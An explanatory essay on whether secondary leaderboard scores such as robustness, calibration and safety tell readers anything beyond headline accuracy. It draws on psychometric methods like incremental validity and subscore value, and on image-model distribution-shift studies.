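# Do secondary leaderboard metrics add information beyond headline accuracy?

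## What could a second score on a leaderboard add to accuracy?

A leaderboard ranks AI models by their results on the same test, called a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with known answers, such as exam questions, photographs to label, or faulty programs to repair. A model's headline accuracy is the share of these items it gets right, and the model with the highest accuracy ranks first.

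Many leaderboards report secondary metrics, which are any scores other than headline accuracy. For example, Scale Labs keeps a leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, and ranks models by accuracy alone. The leaderboard also lists each model's calibration error, which measures the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Scale Labs describes calibration error as important, though it doesn't affect the ranking. A secondary metric adds information beyond accuracy, and so is worth reporting, when it tells readers something about a model that they couldn't have predicted from its accuracy.

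### The common secondary metrics

Most secondary metrics go under one of six names, although researchers do not all use the names in the same way.

Robustness is the degree to which a model's accuracy stays the same when the test changes in harmless ways, such as a spelling mistake in a question. Consistency is whether a model does the same thing each time it meets the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline's customer service system that approves a refund request on three attempts and refuses the identical request on two.

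Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

Fairness scores compare how well a model serves different groups of people. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), for example, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) rewrote test questions from Standard American English into African American English to see whether accuracy fell.

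Safety is the vaguest of the six names. Many researchers take it to include resistance to misuse, such as refusing to help with a crime even when a user presents the request as fiction. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for how much damage a system does when it fails at a legitimate task.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes the usual distinction between truthful statements, which match the world, and honest ones, which match what the speaker believes. If a model gives the correct date of a battle when asked neutrally, but a wrong date when the user has already suggested that wrong date, its error is a failure of honesty rather than a lack of knowledge.

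### Why the extra columns are a puzzle

Researchers began asking for secondary metrics because they thought accuracy hid too much. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) treated the leaderboard and the practitioner as two consumers that value the same models differently. A gain in accuracy counts on a leaderboard only if it moves a model up the ranking, whereas a practitioner can benefit from any gain. Practitioners also find a model less useful if it is large or slow, which leaderboards ignore. Liang and colleagues added that a model can score well on average and still fail one group of users most of the time.

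A second score can closely follow accuracy across a set of models and still reveal a large drop in one model's performance. Many of the new scores ranked models almost as accuracy did, and HELM found strong correlations between accuracy, robustness and fairness. But one model in that study ranked third on a reading test, with 72.6%, and fell to 38.9% when the testers introduced typos and similar errors.

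Suppose an airline wants a model for its help desk and finds five candidates on a leaderboard. Besides headline accuracy, the leaderboard lists each model's accuracy on the same requests after testers have reworded them, and its number of serious errors, such as refunds to the wrong customer, per 1,000 requests.

| Model | Headline accuracy | Accuracy on reworded requests | Serious errors per 1,000 requests |
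|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 20 |
| B | 85% | 75% | 6 |
| C | 80% | 69% | 24 |
| D | 75% | 66% | 5 |
| E | 70% | 60% | 12 |

The models rank in the same order on reworded requests as on headline accuracy, so the reworded scores give the airline no reason to prefer a different model. They are a reason to expect lower accuracy in use, because reworded requests are closer to what real customers type. If the help desk needs 85% accuracy to be worth running, A and B both qualify on headline accuracy, but no model qualifies on reworded requests.

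Ranking the models by serious errors changes their order. Model A fails least often, but 20 of its 100 failures are serious. Model B fails 150 times in 1,000, but only 6 of those failures are serious. If staff check every answer before it goes out, A is probably still the better purchase, since a person will catch most of the bad refunds. If the model acts on its own, B looks better, which the airline could not have seen from accuracy alone.

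### Order, level and kind of failure

The airline's two extra columns give different information. A secondary metric can show how models rank, how well they perform, or what kind of failure causes their mistakes, and it may be redundant for one of these purposes but useful for another.

Order is the easiest to check. Kendall's tau is a common measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the number of model pairs that the two columns rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Five models make ten pairs. Reworded accuracy ranks all ten the same way as headline accuracy, for a tau of 1. The serious errors column ranks four the same way and six the opposite way, for a tau of −0.2.

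Real rewording experiments give results much like the invented column. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) took six multiple-choice benchmarks, had one language model write five new wordings of each question, and tested 34 models on them. On every benchmark, tau between the original ranking and the ranking on reworded questions was above 0.9, so the two rankings disagreed on roughly one pair in twenty at most. The rewording therefore added little information about the models' order.

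That does not hold for every harmless change. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) reports tests of 11 models on MMLU, a popular 57-subject exam, with small changes to its format, such as reordering the answer options or replacing their letters with unusual symbols. One such change moved 5 of the 11 models to a new rank and lowered tau to 0.564, equivalent to about 12 of the 55 pairs of models trading places. One model, Yi-6b, fell from third place to seventh or eighth under some of the changes. The set of models compared probably matters too. The models that Lunardi and colleagues compared ranged in average accuracy from 24%, about what guessing yields, to 87%, so many were probably too far apart for a change of a few points to swap them.

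A second score can also show how far accuracy falls when the test changes. In the same rewording experiment, the ranking held, but 28 of the 34 models did worse on reworded MMLU questions than on the originals, 5 did about as well and 1 did better. Anyone deciding whether to use a model at all, rather than which one to use, needs the lower score. But if every model loses about the same amount, the loss mostly reflects the test, and a footnote ("expect ten points less on reworded questions") would serve as well as a column. A column is more useful when the losses differ between models, as in HELM, where one model lost 34 points.

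Accuracy is least helpful for telling kinds of failure apart, because it counts every wrong answer the same. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file management systems that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes misnames a folder, which takes a few seconds to fix. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, and has once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. Failures can also differ in how predictable they are. If a system succeeds on the same 60% of tasks every time, its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. The owner can't do this with a system that succeeds 60% of the time on every task.

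This kind of score should be read alongside accuracy, though. Lunardi and colleagues also measured how often each model gave the same answer to all the wordings of a question. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough guide to its size), the more accurate models were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, and the most consistent models often gave the same wrong answer to every wording. Six models at the bottom of the table had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all near chance, which is what one would expect from models that pick the same option number for every question and are therefore perfectly consistent.

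### Capability under another name, or a separate axis

Researchers divide roughly into two camps over these results. Ren and colleagues argue that many scores with reassuring names measure general capability. They borrow a term from psychology, the jangle fallacy, for the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. In their comparison, about half of the safety benchmarks correlated with a capability score, a single number that summarises a model's results on many ability tests. They worry that if a bigger model scores better on a "safety" benchmark simply because it is bigger, a company can present ordinary progress as safety work, and researchers may spend their time on problems that the next model would have solved anyway. They also distrust purely verbal arguments, because one can argue equally plausibly for or against almost any quality being distinct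 from capability. They therefore want the designers of new safety benchmarks to measure and publish the correlation with capability.

A high correlation with accuracy is evidence against a benchmark measuring something separate. But they caution that a low correlation does not show that the benchmark is good, since random scores would also be uncorrelated with accuracy.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) extend this position to robustness in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They ran nine models on six datasets under 24 conditions each, varying the wording, the worked examples in the prompt, the randomness of the output and other factors. They called a model robust on a question if all 24 outputs agreed. Performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness, and they conclude that measuring robustness may deserve less effort because models become robust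 once they master a task.

That figure pools easy datasets with hard ones. Every model does well on film reviews and badly on graduate-level science, in both accuracy and robustness, and this alone raises the correlation. Leaderboard readers usually compare models on one test, where accuracy predicts robustness less well. On the film reviews, all nine models scored between 95% and 97%, while their robustness ranged from 81% to 94%. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, two versions of the same model family were one point apart in accuracy, but one was robust on 78% of questions and the other on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report these gaps and regard them as modest beside the overall trend, but 22 points is a large difference for someone choosing between those two models. They did not test closed commercial models or deliberate attacks, and they caution against assuming that the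 pattern carries over.

Rabanser and colleagues argue the opposite, that reliability is a separate dimension from accuracy. They study agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. Drawing on standards from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where good average performance is not enough to certify a machine, they divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's confidence is a guide to its success) and safety. They report that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose quickly but reliability improved only a little.

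They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will automatically be reliable. A model that is always right is always consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by claiming certainty every time. They agree, but reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy. Agents still fall well short of that on realistic tasks, and researchers write harder tests whenever models catch up with the old ones. Below 100%, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They also acknowledge that not every kind of reliability is desirable in every setting. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas each time would be highly consistent but not very useful.

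The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest, and both can be right because they ask different questions. Ren and colleagues mostly ask whether a score ranks models, from very small to very large, in the same order as capability does. Rabanser and colleagues mostly ask what separates two agents that are equally accurate. Both camps also favour designing scores that remove the effect of accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows why this is needed: common calibration scores shift with accuracy even when two models express confidence in exactly the same way. For robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under disturbance by ordinary accuracy. By that measure, the five models on the invented leaderboard keep between 86% and 89% of their accuracy on reworded requests, so the robustness column barely separates them once accuracy is taken out.

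They disagree mainly about what will happen as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues would move research effort away from any quality that improves with capability and toward problems that persist. Rabanser and colleagues think the persistent problems include consistency and an agent's ability to recognise which of its own attempts will fail, and that developers will not fix these without a score to improve.

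## How can one test whether a score adds information?

Psychologists and exam boards had to work out whether a score adds information long before AI leaderboards existed. A psychologist with a new personality test had to show that it was worth using over a short interview that cost less, and an exam board had to decide whether to report a mathematics mark beside a candidate's total. AI researchers have borrowed most of their methods. The simplest only compares two rankings, and the more demanding ones test whether a new score helps predict something that accuracy cannot.

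### Rank correlation and partial correlation

A correlation measures how closely two columns of numbers follow a straight line. It ranges from 1, when they lie exactly on a rising line, to −1, when they lie exactly on a falling one. Its square is the share of the variation in one column that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 36%. Rank correlations, such as Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation, use only the order of the scores. Spearman's replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. On the airline's invented leaderboard, tau between accuracy and fewest serious errors was −0.2, while Spearman's correlation is −0.3, so readers shouldn't compare one study's tau directly with another's Spearman correlation.

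A high rank correlation shows that a new score ranks models in much the same order as the leaderboard, but it doesn't show why. Strong models do well on almost every test, so two tests can rank a panel of models similarly even if they measure quite different things.

Partial correlation deals with this overlap. It estimates how two columns would correlate among models that all had the same score on a third. Suppose a company cares about customer satisfaction after a month with each model. Across its panel, accuracy correlates 0.6 with satisfaction and a new score correlates 0.5, so the new score looks almost as useful as accuracy. Whether it adds anything depends on how strongly it correlates with accuracy itself. Write S for the new score, A for accuracy and O for the outcome:

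partial correlation = [r(S,O) − r(A,O) × r(S,A)] ÷ √[(1 − r(A,O)²) × (1 − r(S,A)²)]

The product on the top line is the correlation the new score would show with satisfaction if accuracy were its only link to it. If the new score and accuracy correlate 0.9, that product is 0.54, which is more than the 0.5 the company observed. The top line is then −0.04, the bottom line is 0.35, and the partial correlation is about −0.11, so the new score is no guide to satisfaction among equally accurate models. If the two scores correlate only 0.3, the product is 0.18 and the partial correlation is about 0.42, so the new score is a useful guide. The partial correlation is zero when the two scores correlate about 0.83, which is 0.5 divided by 0.6.

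### Predicting an outcome outside the test

The psychologist Lee Sechrest named this requirement incremental validity in 1963. According to Hunsley and Meyer's *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, he argued that a test had to improve on information psychologists collect anyway, such as a brief interview or a short case history, and preferably on cheaper tests too, rather than just predict better than chance. On a leaderboard, the information already available is accuracy.

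Researchers usually check incremental validity with nested regressions. A regression is a formula that predicts an outcome from one or more scores, with weights chosen to fit the data as closely as possible. The researcher first predicts the outcome from accuracy alone, then adds the new score and measures how much more of the variation in the outcome the formula accounts for. In the company's case, accuracy alone accounts for 36% of the variation in satisfaction. Adding a new score that correlates 0.3 with accuracy raises this to 47%, but adding one that correlates 0.9 raises it only to 37%.

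The order of entry matters. If the company entered the new score first, the analysis would attribute 25% of the variation to it in both cases, including everything it shares with accuracy. Hunsley and Meyer therefore want researchers to fix the order in advance, with cheap, routine information first.

They also discuss how large a gain must be to matter. In hiring, tests of general mental ability correlate 0.51 with job performance, and adding a sample of the actual work raises the combined correlation to 0.63. Gains that large are unusual. They suggest that a third predictor makes a reasonable contribution if it explains an additional two to four percentage points of the variation.

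The outcome has to be measured independently of the scores. Hunsley and Meyer give the example of teachers who rate their pupils' intelligence after seeing the pupils' intelligence test results. Their knowledge of the results makes the test look better than it is. The company would have the same problem if its customers had looked up the leaderboard before rating the models.

### Translated and native exams

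Developers often measure a model's ability in a smaller language with a machine translation of MMLU instead of questions written in that language. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) used nested regressions to test whether the translated score is a good stand-in for a native one. They ran 29 models on translated MMLU and on native tests in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian, which gave seven pairs of tests.

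One study first predicted a model's native score from its size and its score on a reading comprehension test in the same language, then added the translated MMLU score to see whether the prediction improved. Because 29 models is a small number for regression, the study repeated the analysis on 5,000 random resamples of the models, and then 17 more times, leaving out a different family of models each time. It called a gain robust if it was statistically significant on the full panel and held up in both checks, marginal if it was significant but failed a check, and null if it was not significant and the resamples were consistent with no effect.

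| Native test | Kendall's tau with translated MMLU | Extra variation explained (percentage points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 12.8 | robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 7.6 | robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1 | robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4 | robust |
| Estonian exam questions (smaller set) | 0.72 | 5.9 | marginal |
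| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9 | marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 | null |

Tau alone would be misleading for the Danish tests. The Danish and translated rankings agree closely, with a tau of 0.82, but the translated score adds less than one point to what size and reading skill already predict. The rankings seem to agree mostly because strong models do well on everything. For the Estonian school exams, tau is 0.88 but the gain is only 2.4 points, partly because the baseline already accounted for 95% of the variation.

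The size of the gain can also be misleading. Adding any predictor to a regression, even a column of random numbers, never lowers the share of variation explained in the same sample. The 3.5-point gain for facts about Sweden could easily be chance, while the smaller gain on the Estonian school exams held up in every check. The 5.9-point gain on the smaller Estonian set was no longer statistically significant when Thellmann and colleagues left out the Qwen models.

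They also added each model's score on the English original to the baseline, in case the translated score reflected only familiarity with MMLU's content. Six of the seven gains remained significant. The exception was the test of Swedish facts, which had the most local content and was also the only one with open-ended questions, so they could not tell which difference explained the result.

### When a subscore is worth printing

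Nested regression needs an outside outcome, and most leaderboards don't have one. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) proposed a criterion that works without one for subscores, the marks for parts of an exam that testing companies print beside the total. Each candidate has a true subscore, roughly the average they would get over many equivalent versions of that part. It can be estimated from either the subscore they got or their total. Haberman recommends reporting the subscore only if it gives the better estimate.

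*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) uses the example of an exam for prospective primary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects. A fictional candidate, Mary, gets 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and 75 overall, where the average is 78.6. Estimating her true mathematics score from her mathematics mark gives 13.1, while estimating it from her total gives 18.3. To choose between the two estimates, Haberman's method measures how much each reduces the squared error of prediction, compared with assuming that every candidate is average.

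For the subscore, that reduction equals its reliability, which is the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of the same test. Mathematics has a reliability of 0.85, and the total achieves 0.76, so the mathematics mark is worth printing. In the other three subjects the total does better:

| Subject | Estimate from the subscore | Estimate from the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 |
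| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Few subscores pass. In a survey of 25 real exams, Sinharay found that 16 had no subscore worth reporting. His simulations suggest that to be worth reporting, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85, after correction for noise. Length alone isn't enough. On one school test, a 55-question vocabulary subscore had a reliability of 0.85, but the total score estimated the true subscore better, at 0.87.

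Short subscores can mislead people who act on them. Sinharay and colleagues split the teachers' exam into three short versions with ten science questions each. On one version, 6,035 candidates scored in roughly the bottom quarter in science, low enough that a college would send them for extra science lessons. On the other two versions, 34% and 49% of these candidates scored above the bottom quarter in science.

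Feinberg and Wainer's *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (2014) restates Haberman's rule in a form that is easy to apply to leaderboards. A subscore is valuable if it predicts a parallel measure of itself better than the total does. A leaderboard's operator could run a safety test twice with different questions, and if the first run predicts the second better than accuracy does, the safety score is worth reporting. If accuracy is measured on separate questions, this is equivalent to checking whether the safety score's reliability is higher than its correlation with accuracy. A safety score with a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6 passes, while one with a reliability of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.7 fails because accuracy would predict a model's true safety score better than the reported safety score would.

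A thin margin may be due to chance. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, showed how to check this with standard statistical tests. An operator can blend a weak column with the total instead of dropping it. On the teachers' exam, a weighted average of subscore and total beat either one alone in all four subjects.

### What noise does to these tests

Even a highly reliable score can be about half noise once accuracy is removed. Suppose a score has a reliability of 0.95, so 5% of its variation is random, and it correlates 0.95 with a noise-free measure of accuracy. Accuracy then accounts for 90.25% of the score's variation and leaves 9.75%. The random 5% is about half of that remainder, so a leaderboard that adjusted this score for accuracy would rank models about half by luck. The score falls exactly at the threshold of Haberman's criterion because its reliability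 equals its correlation with accuracy.

Haberman (2008) shows in *Subscores and Validity* that the share of the variation in any outcome that a subscore explains beyond the total can't exceed the reliability of what is left of the subscore after removing the total. For the score above, this reliability is about 0.49. In practice the gain will be far smaller, because accuracy will already have explained much of the outcome.

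Noise can also make a redundant score look distinct. Two tests of the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.5, will correlate only 0.5. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In one of Feinberg and Wainer's examples, from an exam for trainee doctors, a subscore correlates 0.61 with the rest of the exam, which rises to 0.82 after correcting for reliabilities of 0.59 and 0.93. A leaderboard column that correlates weakly with accuracy may therefore add information or may just be a short, noisy test, and readers can't tell which unless the operator publishes its reliability.

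Noise in the accuracy column causes the opposite problem, because controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of the overlap. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which rise together because both depend on the temperature. Over 120 days the two correlated 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repeats of the simulation, ice cream sales seemed to add information about deaths beyond the heat ratings.

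The risk grows with sample size, since a larger sample makes a small leftover correlation statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate false alarm rates for several typical studies with an intended rate of 5%. With 30 cases and a reliability of 0.8, the rate is 7%. With 3,000 cases and a reliability of 0.4, it is 48%, even though they assume weaker correlations in the second case. Most AI panels contain a few dozen models, so the inflation is probably modest when the benchmark is long. It is worse when researchers use accuracy on one short benchmark to stand in for general ability.

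Hunsley and Meyer point out that a second measure of the same quality can improve predictions just by being more reliable than the first. This gain is useful if the goal is only better predictions, but it is not evidence that the second measure captures anything different.

### Why the leaders can differ when the panel does not

Correlations also depend on how widely the panel's accuracies are spread. Suppose a score correlates 0.9 with accuracy over a panel that runs from tiny models to the best. Accuracy accounts for 81% of the score's variation, and the other 19% is scatter. If only the leading models are kept, and their accuracies spread a third as widely, the variation due to accuracy falls to a ninth, from 81 units to 9, while the scatter stays at 19. Accuracy now accounts for 9 units out of 28, or 32%, so the correlation drops to about 0.57. This effect is called range restriction.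 The calculation assumes that the same straight-line relationship and the same amount of scatter hold across the whole range.

A score that is redundant over the whole panel can therefore still separate the leaders, the models most buyers choose between. Whether it separates them usefully depends on its noise. If 5 of the 19 units of scatter are noise, the other 14 are real differences, and half of the score's variation among the leaders is information that accuracy doesn't give. If the score's reliability is only 0.81, all 19 units are noise, and any differences among the leaders that accuracy doesn't explain are due to chance.

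### The capability score and its limits

One benchmark is a noisy measure of general ability, so Ren and colleagues combined twelve. They ran 26 chat models on tests of school and university knowledge, mathematics, common sense, logic, medicine and text comprehension. They rescaled each test to the same average and spread so that tests with more varied scores did not count for more. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varies most across models. This combination, the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variation across the twelve tests. Each model's capability score is its position on this component. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest score, 4.85, and the smallest Qwen1.5 model scored −7.56.

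For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues arranged the scores so that higher meant safer and computed the Spearman correlation with the capability score. They treated correlations below 40% (0.4) as low. By comparison, they note that scores on the SAT and ACT mathematics tests, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Their twelve ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

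The 40% bar is a convention, and a benchmark between 40% and 67.5% is neither clearly distinct nor as redundant as a typical ability test. With 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7, so a benchmark just under the bar could be unrelated to capability or as closely tied to it as the ability tests are to one another. Eight of the 26 models belong to the Qwen1.5 family, so the panel has fewer than 26 independent cases.

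The bar also has no lower limit. That suits Ren and colleagues, who are concerned about bigger models being mistaken for safer ones, but it doesn't suit every reader. A score that correlates at −0.8 with capability is as predictable from it as one that correlates at 0.8, so it adds just as little about the order of the models for a reader who already has the capability score.

The choice of panel matters at least as much. All 26 models have public weights and range from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. The spread of capability scores among the top seven is only about 0.3 times that of the whole panel, close to the case worked out above. A safety benchmark with a 0.9 correlation with capability across all 26 could be expected to have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 among those seven. Correlations can also shift for less predictable reasons. In other studies, one correlation disappeared when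 the panel grew from 7 models to 18, and another changed sign between panels.

A single capability score may also be too coarse a control, since it leaves out 29% of the variation in the ability tests. Zhu (2026) examined this in *One Capability or Many?*, using a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The snapshot had 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic, built to resemble paid professional work.

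The twelve benchmarks measured one thing by the standard rule for counting dimensions. Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three summary numbers accounted for 81%. The three numbers did better than the average with linear formulas, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. They also did better on seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks. A researcher who controls only for one overall index may therefore conclude that a new score adds information when the other columns already contain it.

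Zhu also found that the main dimension closely followed the models' release dates. Much of the difference between models on a leaderboard therefore reflects how recent they are, which is of little help to a buyer choosing among models released within a few months of each other. Zhu recommends that benchmark builders remove the effect of release date before checking whether a new test measures something separate, and then check whether several summary numbers from the other benchmarks predict its scores better than one does.

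## Does accuracy on unfamiliar data follow ordinary accuracy?

The data a model receives in use usually differ from its training data. A hospital may buy a scan-reading model trained on other hospitals' patients, and a wildlife survey may set up cameras in a forest that appears in none of the training photographs. Researchers call test data in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. A model's accuracy on out-of-distribution data, or shifted accuracy, is usually lower than its ordinary accuracy on in-distribution data.

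Accuracy on unfamiliar data helps a buyer choose between models only if ordinary accuracy doesn't already predict it. Small image classifiers take little enough compute to train by the thousand, so researchers have tested this relationship on far more models than the few dozen in most studies of language models.

### Thousands of models close to one line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models, including modern neural networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by copying the labels of the most similar training images. Each model learned from one of five datasets: CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), satellite images, animal photographs from camera traps, and computer-drawn household objects whose position the model had to estimate.

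Miller and colleagues then plotted each model as a point, with ordinary accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other. They scaled both axes with the probit function, which turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so a rise from 84% to 98% covers about the same distance as a rise from 50% to 84%. Percentages stop at 0 and 100, so they can follow a straight line only over part of their range. The points fell much closer to a straight line on the probit scale than on the percentage scale.

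The table shows the fit for nine of the comparisons. R² is the share of the variation in probit-scaled shifted accuracy that the line explains.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A repeat collection made by the same procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
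| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | A repeat collection made by the same procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| Household objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps (models pretrained on ImageNet) | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps (models trained from scratch) | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

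For most of these shifts, the shifted score adds almost no information about how the models rank beyond ordinary accuracy. The camera traps are an exception, because the line leaves nearly half of the variation among models trained from scratch unexplained.

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. On CIFAR-10, even models trained on 1% of the pictures stayed on the same line as those trained on all of them. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts like the repeat collections, the line predicts shifted accuracy to within one percentage point for any model trained in the standard way on the original data. If so, two models several points apart would almost never swap ranks, though two leaders half a point apart still could.

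### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of the data that produces such a line. It has two classes, and the examples of each form a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. A linear classifier projects the points onto one direction and cuts halfway between the clouds. The probit of its accuracy equals the distance from a cloud's centre to the cut, measured in units of the cloud's width.

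Now the data shift. The distance between the centres is multiplied by α, the width of the clouds by γ, and both centres also move in some random direction. The first two changes multiply every classifier's number by the same factor, α/γ. The random movement hardly matters, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. So for every linear classifier:

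probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(ordinary accuracy)

The error in this approximation shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7 and γ = 1, linear classifiers fell on the predicted line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers did too, although the proof does not cover them. On that line, a model with 84% ordinary accuracy gets about 76% on the shifted data.

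The simplified model also suggests that the line should fail if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift to lower their accuracy, as an attacker would, or if the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. The line can also fail if a classifier has trained on extra data that contain information about the shift, which would put that classifier above the line.

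Miller and colleagues tested the last of these on CIFAR-10. When they added random noise equally strong in every direction, which changes the shape, R² was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same shape as the variation in the pictures, R² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that shape matters for noise, but they don't have a theory that distinguishes fog, which gives a clean line, from the many other changes a picture can undergo.

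Mania and Sra proposed another explanation, which doesn't assume that the data form round clouds. Models' accuracies on the two datasets fall along a line if any given example is about as likely to appear in one dataset as in the other, and if a weaker model seldom gets right what a stronger one gets wrong. Both conditions are plausible when the shift is mild.

The line fits very poorly on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of breast cancer patients' tissue. Models classify each image by whether it contains tumour, and the shifted images come from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. On this test, only the shifted score shows which models are usable.

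### Effective robustness

When the line holds, researchers need a score for how far a model departs from it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on shifted data and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but only because it was more accurate to begin with.

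They define effective robustness as a model's shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for it:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β is the prediction from a line fitted only to standard models, whose developers took no special steps to make them robust. A standard model should score about zero.

Suppose the line for some test is probit(shifted) = 0.9 × probit(ordinary) − 0.5. A model with 76% ordinary accuracy has a probit of 0.71, so its predicted shifted probit is 0.9 × 0.71 − 0.5 = 0.14, or about 55% accuracy. If the model gets 60% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is about 5 points. A model on the line would need 80% ordinary accuracy to reach 60%. Another model, with 90% ordinary accuracy and 74% shifted accuracy, has an effective robustness of zero because the line predicts 74% for it, but it is still the better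 choice for a buyer whose data resemble the shifted test.

Effective robustness is also easy to inflate. Miller and colleagues note that a model that sometimes answers at random will rise above the line. On a ten-class test, replacing half of the 90% model's answers with random guesses lowers its ordinary accuracy to 50% and its shifted accuracy to 42%. The line predicts a shifted accuracy of only 31% for a model with 50% ordinary accuracy, so the altered model has 11 points of effective robustness.

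Taori and colleagues therefore pair effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model before its developers tried to make it robust. On a test of neighbouring video frames, image models trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5 points. Their accuracy fell less than expected between the ordinary and shifted tests, but it was lower on both than before this training. On a leaderboard that showed only effective robustness, they would have looked like an improvement.

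### Models that leave the line

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They found that most techniques for making models robust did not help with natural shifts, such as photographs collected by other people in other settings. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but it did not help consistently. On naturally shifted data, one model trained on about a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points higher than its ordinary accuracy predicted, while another trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection scored slightly lower than predicted.

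CLIP, an OpenAI model, brought much larger gains. It was trained on 400 million captioned images, compared with 1.2 million images in ImageNet's standard training set. In slides on CLIP's robustness, Fang, Wortsman and colleagues list gains of 6 to 74 points on five shifted versions of ImageNet. CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in several ways, so the gains could have come from the amount of data, its variety, the captions or the training method. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* and concluded that the more diverse training data was the main one.

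The source of the training data matters as well as the amount. *Quality Not Quantity* compared CLIP models trained on six public collections of captioned images. The models' robustness varied greatly from one shifted test to another, and no collection was best on all of them.

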